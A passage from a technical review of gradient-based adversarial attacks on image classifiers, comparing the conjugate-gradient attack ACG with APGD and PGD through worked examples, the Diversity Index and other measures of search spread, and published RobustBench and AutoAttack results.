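$$f(u_1, u_2) = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_1^2 - 0.45u_2^2$$

Its gradient is (1 + *u*<sub>1</sub>, 1 − 0.9*u*<sub>2</sub>). At the centre of the box, the gradient and the first search direction are both (1, 1), so a step of 2ε leads to the corner (1, 1). The gradient there is (2, 0.1), and ACG computes

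$$y = (1, 1) - (2, 0.1) = (-1, 0.9)$$

$$\beta = \frac{(-2)(-1) + (-0.1)(0.9)}{(1)(-1) + (1)(0.9)} = \frac{1.91}{-0.1} = -19.1$$

$$s = (2, 0.1) - 19.1 \cdot (1, 1) = (-17.1, -19.0)$$

The gradient is positive for both pixel values, but both entries of the new direction are negative. The inner product of the gradient and the new direction is −36.1, so the direction points downhill to first order. It still points downhill after ACG takes the signs of its entries. If both pixel values fall by a small amount *t*, the loss falls by about 2.1*t*, the largest first-order fall that any change of that size can cause. ACG crosses the whole diagonal to (−1, −1), while PGD would stay at (1, 1).

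On this loss the jump is a mistake, because the corner (1, 1) has the highest loss in the box, 2.05, and (−1, −1) has the lowest, −1.95. ACG records its best point, so the jump wastes iterations but doesn't lose the result. If the loss had another peak close to the opposite corner, the same jump could lead the search to an adversarial example that PGD would have missed. The formula for β uses no information about the far side of the box, so the search would jump in either case.

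β is so large because the line search is missing. The denominator of β is the slope along the old direction before the last step, minus the slope along that direction after it. An exact line search continues until the second slope is zero, so the denominator equals the first slope, which is positive. In the box example, the loss was still rising when the search reached the edge of the box. The slope along (1, 1) was 2 before the step and 2.1 after it, so the denominator was only −0.1.

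The next iteration uses the rule for division by zero. At (−1, −1) the gradient is (0, 1.9), so *y* is (2, −1.8) and its inner product with the old direction is −34.2 + 34.2 = 0. ACG therefore sets β to 0 and follows the gradient to (−1, 1). On a quadratic, this inner product is zero whenever ACG moves straight back along the line of its previous move, because it has just made *s* conjugate to that line.

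The same rule applies when projection cancels a whole step, because the search point doesn't move, the gradient doesn't change, and *y* is zero. ACG can differ from PGD only where the loss is nonlinear, since on an exactly linear loss *y* is zero at every iteration and the two methods visit the same points if they use the same step sizes.

### What remains of the classical guarantees

The finite-step guarantee doesn't apply to ACG. The guarantee requires a quadratic with a single peak, exact line searches, movement along the computed direction, and no constraints. A neural network's loss isn't generally quadratic, and ACG uses a preset step-size schedule instead of a line search, moves along the signs of the computed direction, and projects its points back into the allowed region. Even on a quadratic loss, the guaranteed maximum for a CIFAR image would be 3,072 steps, while the standard run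 has 100.

ACG also doesn't guarantee that each direction points uphill. After an exact line search, the loss has zero slope along the old direction, so adding any multiple of that direction to the new gradient still gives an uphill direction. Without the line search, a large β can make the direction point downhill, as in the box example.

Conjugacy holds only until ACG takes the signs of *s*. By construction, the inner product of *s* and *y* is zero (17.1 − 17.1 = 0 in the box example). But the attack moves along (−1, −1), whose inner product with *y* is 0.1, and projection may change the move further.

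Classical theory therefore gives no reason to expect ACG to spread out its search points or find more adversarial examples. It explains how to reach the maximum quickly when there is only one. The jumps across the box arise under conditions that the theory excludes, so experiments are needed to show whether they help.

### The choice of β

Yamamura and colleagues tested seven formulas for β on three CIFAR-10 models, and Hestenes–Stiefel gave the best results. On one model its attack success rate was 55.77%, against 48.88% for Fletcher–Reeves. By contrast, in Yamamura and colleagues' 2024 results, APGD and ACG differed by less than one percentage point on each of 30 models when both used the CW loss. Adding some multiple of the previous direction is therefore not enough to make a strong attack, and a poor formula for β may lower the success rate by more than switching from APGD to ACG raises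 it.

The box example shows how the formulas can diverge at the corner (1, 1):

| Formula | β | New direction | Next point |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 (PGD) | 0 | (2, 0.1) | (1, 1) |
| Fletcher–Reeves | 2.005 | (4.005, 2.105) | (1, 1) |
| Polak–Ribière | 0.955 | (2.955, 1.055) | (1, 1) |
| Hestenes–Stiefel | −19.1 | (−17.1, −19.0) | (−1, −1) |

Fletcher–Reeves can never produce a negative β, and a little algebra shows how close it comes to ordinary momentum. Dividing its direction by the squared length of the current gradient gives

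$$\frac{s^{(k)}}{\lVert g^{(k)} \rVert_2^2} = \frac{g^{(k)}}{\lVert g^{(k)} \rVert_2^2} + \frac{s^{(k-1)}}{\lVert g^{(k-1)} \rVert_2^2}$$

The division doesn't affect the signs, so apart from the returns to the best point, the attack steps along the signs of a running sum of all the gradients so far, each divided by its squared length. Momentum FGSM with a decay factor of 1 does the same, except that it divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values. Old gradients keep their full weight in such a sum, so its signs may become slow to change. This could explain the lower success rate, but the comparison didn't test it, and the formulas differ in the size of β as well as in its sign.

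Two of the other formulas, Polak–Ribière and a more recent one by Hager and Zhang, seem to have the wrong sign in the appendix of the 2022 paper. If the experiments used these versions, the results are weak evidence of how the correct formulas would perform.

There is a similar discrepancy for ACG. The 2022 paper and slides give β as above, but Yamamura and colleagues' 2024 paper adds a minus sign. Only the 2022 version makes the inner product of *s* and *y* zero. With the 2024 version, β in the quadratic example is −81/121, and the new direction is a multiple of (−1, 10), which misses the summit. The highest value on that line is −32.8, lower than the −24.6 that steepest ascent reaches at the same step. In the box example, β becomes 19.1, the direction becomes (21.1, 19.2), and the search stays at (1, 1) instead of crossing to the opposite corner.

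The extra minus sign may be only a misprint. The 2024 paper plots the absolute value of β, so confirming which sign the experiments used would require checking the code that produced the plots. Implementing the attack from the 2024 formula as printed gives a different method from the 2022 ACG.

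## How can the spread of search points be measured?

Step length alone doesn't show how widely an attack searches, because an attack can take long steps and still visit very little of the box. In an earlier example with two pixel values, PGD with a fixed step of 2ε moved 71% of the diagonal's length at every iteration but only alternated between two corners.

Yamamura and colleagues proposed the Diversity Index (DI) in 2022 to measure the spread of search points. They borrowed the terms "diversification" and "intensification" from research on metaheuristics, which are general search methods for problems with many local peaks. Diversification means searching widely across the search region, and intensification means searching closely around a good point. They consider a search intensified when its recent points form clusters, and diversified otherwise.

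### Computing the Diversity Index

DI treats the search points as a network. Choose a distance θ and link every two points that are at most θ apart. The neighbours of a point are the points it has links to. Its local clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of neighbours that also have a link between them:

$$C_v(\theta) = \frac{\text{linked pairs among the neighbours of } v}{\text{all pairs of neighbours of } v}$$

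The average of this coefficient over all the points is *C*(θ), and *h*(θ) = 1 − *C*(θ). DI is the average of *h* over all values of θ from 0 to *M*:

$$\text{DI} = \frac{1}{M}\int_0^M h(\theta)\, d\theta$$

*M* is the largest distance between any two points of the feasible region. For the box, that is the length of the diagonal.

Averaging over θ avoids having to decide how close two points must be to belong together. If the points form tight clusters, even a small θ links all the points within each cluster, so *h* falls to zero early. Otherwise, *h* stays high until θ is large.

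Yamamura and colleagues compute DI at each iteration from the ten latest search points, so each value describes only the last nine moves. They plot the average DI over 10,000 images.

Yamamura and colleagues call *C*(θ) the "global clustering coefficient". They calculate it by averaging the local coefficients, which gives every point the same weight. The name often refers to a different quantity, which pools the pairs of neighbours of all the points and measures the share of pairs that are linked, so points with many neighbours count for more.

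Their formula also leaves the coefficient undefined for a point with fewer than two neighbours, because with no pairs of neighbours it becomes zero divided by zero. The calculations below set it to 0, which fits their remark that DI is relatively large when no cluster has more than two points. Setting it to 1 would give ten widely scattered points a DI near zero, which can't be what they intended.

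### Six points on a line

Suppose the region is a line of length 4, so *M* = 4, and a search visits six evenly spaced points from 0 to 3.2. Neighbouring points are 0.64 apart.

Below θ = 0.64 there are no links. From 0.64 to just below 1.28, each point is linked only to the points next to it, which are not linked to each other, so *C* is still 0. At θ = 1.28, each point is also linked to those two places away. The point at 1.28 then has four neighbours, at 0, 0.64, 1.92 and 2.56. Three of the six pairs among them are linked, so its coefficient is 0.5. The same calculation gives 1 for each end point and 2/3 for the points next to the ends, and the average over all six points is 0.722.

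| θ | *C*(θ) | *h*(θ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.28 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.28 to 1.92 | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| 1.92 to 2.56 | 0.844 | 0.156 |
| 2.56 to 3.2 | 0.933 | 0.067 |
| 3.2 to 4 | 1 | 0 |

The area under *h* is 1.28 + 0.64 × (0.278 + 0.156 + 0.067), or 1.60. Dividing by 4 gives a DI of 0.40.

Now suppose that the six points are at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 3, 3.1 and 3.2, so that they span the same range but form two clusters. When θ reaches 0.2, each cluster becomes a complete triangle and *h* drops from 1 to 0. It stays at 0 until θ reaches 2.8, when the first link between the clusters appears. That link gives two of the points a neighbour that isn't linked to their other neighbours, so *h* rises again, but never above 0.28, and it is 0 again from θ = 3.2 onwards. The area is only 0.27, and DI is about 0.07.

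With the pooled version of the clustering coefficient, the two values would be 0.43 and 0.08. The choice makes little difference here, but anyone who reimplements DI with a library function should check which version it computes.

### What a low value can mean

A low DI is not enough to conclude that an attack has stayed in one place, because DI combines how clustered the points are and how far apart they are in a single number. DI is low for the two clusters, so a search that keeps crossing between two distant areas can score as low as one that hardly moves. Halving all the distances between the points halves DI, so six evenly spaced points on a stretch of length 0.54 also have a DI of about 0.07.

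The order in which a search visits the points doesn't affect its DI either. A search that goes through one cluster and then the other has the same DI as one that jumps between them at every step, although the second search travels more than four times as far.

PGD's endless alternation between two corners is an extreme case. Its last ten points are five copies of each corner. The copies of each corner are all linked to one another even at θ = 0, and at larger θ all ten points are linked, so DI is exactly 0. However, Yamamura and colleagues define DI for a set of points, and a mathematical set doesn't contain duplicates. An implementation has to keep the repeated points, because removing them would leave only two points, neither of which could have two neighbours, and DI would then be 1, its highest possible value.

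DI can also miss spread over a whole run because its window holds only ten points. An attack that spent twenty iterations in one small area, then twenty in another, and so on, could cover much of the box while its DI stayed close to zero almost throughout. DI rises only slightly and briefly when the attack moves between areas. Suppose nine points are almost identical and the tenth is 71% of the diagonal away. The tenth point has no neighbours until θ reaches that distance, so *h* is 0.1 until then and DI is 0.07. If the next point lands beside the tenth, DI rises to 0.14. A third point in the new area completes a triangle, and DI falls back to almost zero.

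### From a line to thousands of pixel values

Randomly chosen points in a box with thousands of dimensions are all about equally far apart. This simplifies DI, but it also makes pictures of points on a line or a plane a poor guide to DI's values on images. The values below are calculated from the definition, not measured from an attack.

If every two points are the same distance *r* apart, there are no links when θ is below *r*, and every possible link exists when θ is above it. So *h* drops from 1 to 0 at *r*, and

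$$\text{DI} = \frac{r}{M}$$

Corners chosen by coin toss are about 71% of the diagonal apart, as calculated earlier. For points drawn uniformly from inside the box, the average squared difference per pixel value is *w*²/6, where *w* is the width of its range, compared with *w*²/2 for the corners. Therefore

$$\text{random corners: } \frac{r}{M} \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}} \approx 0.71, \qquad \text{uniform random points: } \frac{r}{M} \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{6}} \approx 0.41$$

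The approximation is close for a CIFAR image. Two random corners differ in 1,536 of the 3,072 pixel values on average, with a standard deviation of about 28, so nearly all the distances among ten such corners are between 0.69 and 0.73 times the diagonal. Very dark and very bright pixels have narrower ranges, but this hardly changes the result because it shortens the distances and the diagonal in the same proportion.

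An attack that chose corners at random would thus get a DI of 0.71, so this value is a better yardstick than the theoretical maximum of 1. If every pair of the ten corners differs in the same share *q* of pixel values, DI is √*q*. A DI of 0.5 then means that each pair differs in a quarter of the pixel values, and a DI of 0.3 means that each pair differs in 9%.

DI is higher for points on the boundary of the box, where distances are largest, so uniform random points score much lower than random corners even though they are scattered throughout the box. This lowers APGD's score relative to ACG's, because APGD's averaging keeps some pixel values off their limits. Like APGD's shorter moves, the lower DI that Yamamura and colleagues measured for it could therefore come partly from the averaging and not only from more stable gradient signs.

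### Measures of distance

Yamamura and colleagues also report the distance between successive search points, and in their 2024 paper they used it instead of DI to describe movement in the input space. This distance is easy to compute and doesn't depend on a window, but a search that retraces its steps can score as high as one that always moves to new points.

Other candidate measures come from work on black-box attacks. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (2017) considers an attacker who sends many malicious samples past a filter and wants them to vary, since a defender can easily blacklist one repeated sample. It measures the spread of the samples that get through in three ways: their standard deviation around the mean, the average distance from each sample to its five nearest neighbours, and the average link length in the minimum spanning tree,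 which is the shortest network that connects all the samples.

Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, use the average pairwise cosine similarity of sign directions. Each direction is a list of +1s and −1s that tells the attack which pixel values to raise and which to lower. For a set of *m* directions,

$$\text{APCS} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

A lower cosine means more variety. For two sign directions that differ in a share *q* of their entries, the cosine is 1 − 2*q*. It is 1 for identical directions, about 0 for random ones, and −1 for opposite ones.

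These measures can give conflicting results for the same search. The table shows five of them, again calculated, for four ways of visiting ten corners of a high-dimensional box. Distances are fractions of the box's diagonal. In the last row, the attack makes each corner by flipping a random sixth of the pixel values of one common corner, so any two of the ten differ in about 28% of their pixel values.

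| Search | DI | Average step | Five nearest neighbours | Spanning-tree link | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random corners, once each | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Five random corners in a cycle, twice each | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Two random corners in alternation, five times each | 0 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Ten corners close to a common one, once each | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

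The average step is the same for the first three searches, although they visit ten, five and two different corners. DI is lower for the search that alternates between two corners, but it is the same for five corners visited twice each as for ten different corners, because pairs don't count as clusters. If the attack had visited each corner at least three times, DI would have been close to zero.

Cosine similarity can't distinguish the last two searches. Two groups of identical points and ten moderately similar points can have the same average, since an average over pairs doesn't record how the similar pairs are grouped. For corners, the standard deviation has the same weakness, because it depends only on the average share of differing pixel values. (The 2017 paper also warns that outliers strongly affect it.)

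The spanning tree gives the most sensible ranking of these four searches. It counts the gap between two clusters once, whereas an average over all pairs counts it for every pair of points on opposite sides. But no measure in the table can distinguish a search that is refining a good area from one that is stuck, because none of them uses the loss.

In an attack studied by Yuan and colleagues, search directions with high cosine similarity evidently tended to fail together. The attacker sees only the model's predicted label and looks for a direction that leads to a chosen wrong class. On CIFAR-10, they generated sets of 200 candidate directions from images of that class. The most uniform sets had an average cosine similarity of 0.91. In these sets, 38% of the directions reached the chosen class, and 73% of the sets contained at least one that did. The most varied sets had an average similarity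 of 0.32. Only slightly more of their directions succeeded, 40%, but 98% of the sets contained a success. If the directions had succeeded or failed independently, practically every set would have contained a success even at the 38% rate.

Yuan and colleagues caution that more variety can discard useful information about the target. On CIFAR-10, directions made from images of the chosen class reached that class 39% of the time, compared with 21% for directions made from images of other classes. These figures describe candidate directions, not the search points of a gradient-based attack. A direction also counted as successful if it reached the class at any distance up to the full brightness range, which is far beyond the usual budget ε.

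### Measures of classes and images

Distances in the input space don't show whether the model's outputs vary. For that, Yamamura and colleagues look at the CW target class. In 2022 they counted how often it switched during an attack. In 2024 they counted how many different classes appeared:

$$\#\text{CTC} = \left|\{c^{(i)} \mid i = 1, \dots, N\}\right|$$

Here *c*<sup>(i)</sup> is the CW target class at iteration *i*. If an attack goes from dog to frog and back ten times, it makes 20 switches but visits only two classes. Counting switches can therefore exaggerate variety, as adding up step lengths does. The number of classes avoids this, but it doesn't reflect how long the attack stays with each class or how close it comes to causing that misclassification. One search point where frog is barely ahead of dog adds as much to the count as 50 points where frog is far ahead.

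The count also depends on the dataset. A CIFAR-10 model has only nine wrong classes and an ImageNet model has 999, so an average of two classes per attack doesn't mean the same thing for both. And the count is a poor measure of distance, as the wavering and roaming searches in the first two-pixel example showed.

Two attacks can be compared by which test images they break, without using the search path. This comparison divides the images into those that both attacks break, those that only the first breaks, those that only the second breaks, and those that neither breaks. Yamamura and colleagues make this comparison in both papers. It is the measure closest to what a defender cares about, because the images that only one attack breaks show what adding that attack to the other would achieve. But it misses differences between the adversarial examples themselves, since two attacks may break exactly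 the same images with completely different changes and different wrong classes.

The comparison also needs a baseline, because two runs of the same attack from different random starting points will usually fool the model on slightly different sets of images, particularly among those that the attack only just succeeds on. A difference can be attributed to the optimiser only if it is larger than the difference between two runs of one optimiser with the same number of steps.

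## Does conjugate-gradient search spread out more and find different adversarial examples?

In 2022, Yamamura and colleagues ran ACG and APGD on the same 64 RobustBench models: 42 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and five for ImageNet. They attacked 10,000 test images on each CIFAR model and 5,000 on each ImageNet model, with the usual budgets. Both attacks maximised the CW loss, followed the same step-size rule and ran for 100 iterations from each starting point, so they differed mainly in their update rule.

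### Success rates

With five restarts, ACG had the higher success rate on 63 of the 64 models, usually by a small margin. The median gap, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.45 percentage points, or 45 images in 10,000. ACG led by 0.14 to 1.18 points on 62 of the 63 models, and by 6.10 points on the other, a CIFAR-10 model by Ding and colleagues.

| Model | APGD, one run | ACG, one run | APGD, five runs | ACG, five runs |
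|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues (a typical gap) | 36.33% | 36.63% | 36.45% | 36.90% |
| CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues | 54.02% | 54.75% | 54.26% | 55.44% |
| CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues (the outlier) | 48.73% | 53.40% | 49.67% | 55.77% |
| CIFAR-100, Addepalli and colleagues (the one loss) | 68.53% | 68.12% | 68.74% | 68.52% |
| ImageNet, Salman and colleagues | 58.88% | 59.36% | 58.96% | 59.92% |

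Yamamura and colleagues did much of their closer analysis on the outlier, so it matters more than one model in 64 normally would. They used it to measure run times, plot how the success rate grows during an attack, and test the effect of changing the update rule partway through. Results from this model may exaggerate how much the update rule matters for other models.

A single ACG run also beat a single APGD run on 63 of the 64 models. Yamamura and colleagues reported in their slides that one ACG run even beat five APGD runs on 49 models. But on 30 models these two results were within 0.1 points of each other, so one ACG run and five APGD runs were about equally strong on nearly half of the models.

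This still saves a lot of computation, since an iteration takes about the same time with either attack. On the outlier model, one run took 6 minutes 45 seconds with APGD and 6 minutes 57 seconds with ACG. Five runs took 22 minutes 6 seconds and 21 minutes 16 seconds. (Five runs probably take only about three times as long as one because the later runs skip images that an earlier run has already broken. That would also explain why ACG was slightly faster over five runs, as it had fewer images left.)

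APGD's success rate rose quickly and had almost levelled off early in the run, whereas ACG's was still rising at the end. When Yamamura and colleagues extended the runs to 1,000 iterations, ACG's average best loss kept improving until the end, while APGD's hardly improved in the late iterations. A single 500-iteration run of ACG from the centre of the box succeeded on almost as many images as five 100-iteration runs, so ACG doesn't need random starting points to make use of extra iterations.

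### Other losses and newer models

ACG also beat APGD on all 64 models when both used the DLR loss, and the median gap was 0.93 points, about twice the gap with CW. Part of the increase comes from APGD doing worse with DLR. On a CIFAR-10 model by Engstrom and colleagues, switching from CW to DLR lowered APGD's success rate from 48.08% to 47.36% and raised ACG's from 49.25% to 49.82%. ACG's lead on this model is 2.46 points with DLR, but only 1.74 if each attack uses the loss that suits it better.

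Yamamura and colleagues compared the attacks again in 2024 on 30 models, including the top ten for each dataset on the RobustBench leaderboard in October 2023. Six of the 30 seem to have been in the 2022 comparison too. Each attack ran once, for 100 iterations, starting from the original image. With the CW loss, ACG beat APGD on 27 models, by 0.17 to 0.70 points. With the DLR loss, it beat APGD on 28, one of them by a single image.

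The three models on which APGD won with the CW loss all come from Bai and colleagues, and each combines two networks. APGD led by 0.19, 0.36 and 0.94 points on these models, but ReACG, the 2024 version of the conjugate-gradient attack ACG, still succeeded on some images where APGD failed.

### Longer moves

ACG's successive search points were farther apart than APGD's, and APGD lost more of its movement to projection. Yamamura and colleagues measured this loss as the distance that projection cancels, divided by the distance the attack actually moves.

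These two measurements largely repeat each other while the step size is 2ε. Suppose that an attack moves between corners, that every pixel value has the full range of 2ε, and that a share *q* of the pixel values flips. A pixel value that flips uses its whole step. One that stays at its limit loses its whole step to projection. The ratio is then

$$\frac{\text{distance cancelled}}{\text{distance moved}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

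and the distance moved is √*q* times the diagonal. If a quarter of the pixel values flip, projection cancels 1.7 times the distance moved. If 1% flip, it cancels about ten times that distance. A plot of one quantity therefore determines the other. APGD's averaging raises its ratio further, since it shortens the actual move without changing how much of the sign step projection cancels. The higher ratio confirms that APGD moves less, but it isn't separate evidence that APGD gets stuck at the edge of the box.

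### Higher Diversity Index

ACG's search points also formed fewer clusters. In Yamamura and colleagues' plots of average DI for one model from each dataset, ACG had a higher DI than APGD during the search, especially while the step size was large. APGD's DI was low from the early iterations on.

DI fell over the run for both attacks. Croce and Hein intended APGD to explore first and refine later, and the fall is some evidence that it does, which nobody had checked before. But APGD's DI started low, so its exploring phase was much less varied than ACG's. In their slides, Yamamura and colleagues credit ACG with "better diversification and enough intensification", and APGD with better intensification.

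Yamamura and colleagues chose these three models because they had the largest differences in success rate on their datasets, and the CIFAR-10 model is the outlier. The curves therefore don't show how large the DI gap is on an ordinary model. Part of the gap may also come from APGD's averaging, which lowers its DI, rather than from the conjugate-gradient direction.

Yamamura and colleagues also plotted DI for the one model on which ACG lost, a CIFAR-100 model by Addepalli and colleagues, and for two other CIFAR-100 models. ACG's DI was lower on this model than on the other two, and APGD's was higher. They suggest that this model needs an intensified search and that such models are rare.

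The DLR results make this explanation doubtful. On the same model, ACG had the higher success rate with DLR, 68.80% to 68.65%. If the model required intensification, changing the loss shouldn't have reversed the result. Both gaps are small, 0.22 points in APGD's favour and 0.15 in ACG's, so the simplest reading is that the two attacks are about equally strong on this model. The plots do fit a looser pattern, in which ACG's advantage in success rate is small where its DI is unusually low.

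### Changing target classes

ACG also changes the class it moves towards more often than APGD does. On CIFAR-10, the CW target class changed at least once in 42.47% of images under ACG, compared with 1.36% under APGD. The average number of switches per image was 2.14 for ACG and 0.02 for APGD. APGD almost always keeps moving towards the wrong class that scored highest at the start. ACG does the same in more than half of the images, but in the rest it switches about five times on average.

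Yamamura and colleagues compared the final target classes of the two attacks to see whether this switching leads to different results. When an attack succeeds, the final target class is the class the model outputs for the adversarial example.

| Outcome | Share of images | Share of this group in which the final classes differ |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks succeed | 42.27% | 6.18% |
| Only APGD succeeds | 0.06% | 11.96% |
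| Only ACG succeeds | 0.68% | 96.14% |
| Both attacks fail | 56.99% | 6.05% |

The most striking figure, 96.14%, applies to fewer than seven images in every thousand. When each group is weighted by its size, the final classes differ for about 6.7% of all images. Only about one in ten of those images comes from the group where ACG alone succeeds.

That group also can't represent the other images, because it includes only images on which APGD failed. Suppose two attacks both pursue the leading wrong class first, but the second tries another class if it can't reach that one. Where the first class works, both attacks succeed with it. The second attack succeeds alone only by reaching a different class, so in 100% of those cases the class it reaches differs from the one the first attack pursued. The figure would be just as high if the attacks produced identical adversarial examples for all the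 other images.

In nearly all the images that only ACG broke, ACG's target class differed from the one APGD was pursuing at the end, so ACG rarely gained its extra successes by reaching a higher loss with the same class. In the few images that only APGD broke, the two classes matched 88% of the time, which suggests that APGD sometimes searches more thoroughly around a good point.

The 6.18% for images that both attacks break probably understates the difference slightly, because the success rates include images that the models misclassify without any attack, about 13% of the CIFAR-10 test images on average. If both attacks leave those images unchanged, the model always outputs the same wrong class for both, and excluding them would raise the share with different classes to about 9%. ACG and APGD would still lead the model to the same wrong class in about nine out of ten successes.

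ACG changes its target class in 42% of images but ends with a different class from APGD in only 7%. APGD hardly ever leaves its first class, so when both attacks end with the same class, it is nearly always the one that led at the start. If the switching figures and the final classes come from the same runs, ACG therefore returned to its first class in about four out of five images where it switched. Most of the switching adds variety during the search that doesn't show up in the final class.

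### Overlap between the images they break

The same four groups show how much the attacks differ in which images they break. The shares match the average over the 42 CIFAR-10 models with five restarts. On average, ACG broke 68 images per model that APGD missed, and APGD broke six that ACG missed. The outlier model alone must account for at least a fifth of ACG's average.

If the random starting points alone explained the difference, the two numbers would be about equal. A split of 68 to six, averaged over so many models, is far too uneven for that, so ACG's small lead is not due to chance.

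ACG also broke almost everything that APGD broke. Adding ACG to APGD gains 0.68 points on average, while adding APGD to ACG gains only 0.06. On these models, ACG mostly extends what APGD achieves, and the two attacks don't have complementary strengths.

### ACG inside AutoAttack

Defenders usually test a model with more than one attack, so it matters whether ACG finds adversarial examples that a good combination of attacks would miss. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, includes a version of APGD that maximises cross-entropy. Yamamura and colleagues replaced that version of APGD with ACG, which also maximised cross-entropy, and compared the success rates with those published for AutoAttack on eight models.

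| Model | AutoAttack as published | With ACG in place of APGD | Difference in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues | 58.56% | 58.60% | +4 |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 40.47% | 40.48% | +1 |
| CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and colleagues | 56.07% | 56.07% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, Rebuffi and colleagues | 43.34% | 43.34% | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, Rice and colleagues | 81.05% | 81.02% | −3 |
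| ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues | 70.78% | 70.76% | −1 |
| ImageNet, Wong and colleagues | 73.76% | 73.80% | +2 |
| ImageNet, Salman and colleagues (ResNet-50) | 65.04% | 65.36% | +16 |

Swapping ACG into AutoAttack made almost no difference on seven of the eight models. AutoAttack has random components, so differences of a few images could be due to chance. On the ImageNet model by Salman and colleagues, the version with ACG found adversarial examples for 16 more of the 5,000 images. That is clearly a larger gain than on the other ImageNet models, but it is only one case, and Yamamura and colleagues compared their result with a published figure instead of running both versions themselves.

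On the outlier model, ACG had beaten APGD by 6.10 points with five restarts and the CW loss. Inside AutoAttack, the difference shrank to 0.04 points. The original AutoAttack also reached 58.56%, more than ACG's 55.77% on its own. The other three attacks in AutoAttack do not use conjugate-gradient search, yet they evidently break the images that APGD misses on this model.

The test is limited evidence about ACG's variety because it used cross-entropy, which pushes towards all the wrong classes at once, whereas Yamamura and colleagues had measured the switching of target classes with the CW loss. ACG might have contributed more with the CW loss. Yamamura and colleagues conclude that ACG is useful as a component of AutoAttack, which is generous given seven near-ties and one gain. Speed is a better argument for ACG, since AutoAttack takes much longer to run.

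### Evidence from other groups

All of these comparisons come from the group that designed ACG. A literature search found no independent group that had rerun ACG against APGD or measured DI for either attack. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025) call ACG powerful in *MOS-Attack*, but they built their own attack, which maximises several losses together, on APGD's update rule.

*SoK* (2024), which compares attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model, lists success rates for ACG and a competing attack, A³, on ten CIFAR-10 models. A³ has the higher rate on nine of them, by 0.31 to 0.98 points. All ten ACG figures match the five-restart results from 2022 to the last digit, so they were almost certainly copied. The comparison therefore shows how ACG's published results rank against A³'s, but doesn't independently confirm that ACG's results can be reproduced.

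The lack of replication is a particular concern here because the typical gap is so small. Cinà and colleagues compared attack libraries and found that implementations of APGD differ widely in strength. A weakness in one group's version could give conjugate-gradient search a consistent lead of half a point on nearly every model. Nothing suggests that this happened, and Yamamura and colleagues published their code, so the comparison would be easy to repeat.

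### How far apart are the final examples?

Measuring how much the adversarial examples themselves differ would require directly comparing the final changes ACG and APGD make to the same image. The same literature search found no such comparison.

The closest work, *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023), compared three other attacks on 200 ImageNet images: the basic iterative method, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool. It measured the cosine similarity between the changes that different attacks made to the same image, counting only the pixels of the labelled object. On a single network, the average similarities ranged from 0.13 to 0.31. If two attacks had changed every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, these similarities would mean that they agreed on the direction for about 57% to 66% of the pixel values,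 compared with 50% for directions chosen at random.

So different attacks can make very different changes to one image. The optimiser may not be responsible, since the three methods also have different objectives. The basic iterative method raises the loss within a fixed limit on the size of the change, while the other two search for a small change that is just enough to alter the model's prediction. There is also no baseline for how much two runs of the same attack differ.

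The similarity also depended strongly on the network. When Menn and colleagues averaged each method's changes over 270 networks, the values rose to 0.40–0.58, or 0.43–0.64 with added random noise. They think averaging removes noise specific to each network and leaves features of the object that all the methods attack. They also argue that adversarial training makes gradients less noisy. If so, the methods' changes may be more alike on adversarially trained models, which Yamamura and colleagues used to test ACG, than on the single network.

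Two other papers provide weaker evidence, and they point in opposite directions. *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning* (2023) describes a classifier that receives an adversarial example and identifies which attack made it and which model it targeted. The paper reports that the classifier did this better than chance for FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, so these attacks must leave different traces. But the Carlini–Wagner changes were much fainter than the others, so the classifier may have relied partly on the size of the changes.

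*Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* (2023) instead emphasises how similar different attacks' changes are. It took the changes that seven gradient-based attacks made to pictures of faces and sorted them into seven clusters, without using the names of the attacks. No attack had a cluster to itself. The basic iterative method and a variant of FGSM with a random first step contributed almost equally to the same three clusters, and each made up 45.5% of one of them. Both step along the sign of the gradient, so the similarity is unsurprising. The clustering may also have grouped changes by face rather than by attack, which would produce mixed clusters even if every attack changed each face differently.

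None of the three papers tested ACG or APGD. A direct test would measure how similar the two attacks' final changes are on images that both break, then do the same for two APGD runs from different starting points. It would show that the optimiser itself makes the final examples more varied only if the changes from ACG and APGD were clearly less similar than those from the two APGD runs.

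## What do other update rules do to the search?

PGD, APGD and ACG all use only the signs of their search direction, so each step tries to change every pixel value by the same amount. Other attacks keep the size of the gradient, scale each pixel value by its own history, vary the step length, or use the curvature of the loss. These choices affect how many pixel values change at an iteration, and so how far apart the search points can be. Researchers have mostly tested such rules by counting successes. One group also measured how far the image moved, but none of the experiments below measured the Diversity Index or the variety of target classes. Claims below about the spread of the search are therefore inferred from the update rules unless a measurement is given.

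### Raw gradients

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, compared PGD's sign step with two rules that keep the gradient's size. Let δ be the change to the original image, *g*(δ) the gradient after that change, and "clip" the operation that resets every entry to between −ε and ε. The three rules are

$$\text{sign PGD:} \quad \delta^{(k+1)} = \text{clip}\left(\delta^{(k)} + \eta \cdot \text{sign}(g(\delta^{(k)}))\right)$$

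$$\text{clipped raw gradient:} \quad \delta^{(k+1)} = \text{clip}\left(\delta^{(k)} + \eta\, g(\delta^{(k)})\right)$$

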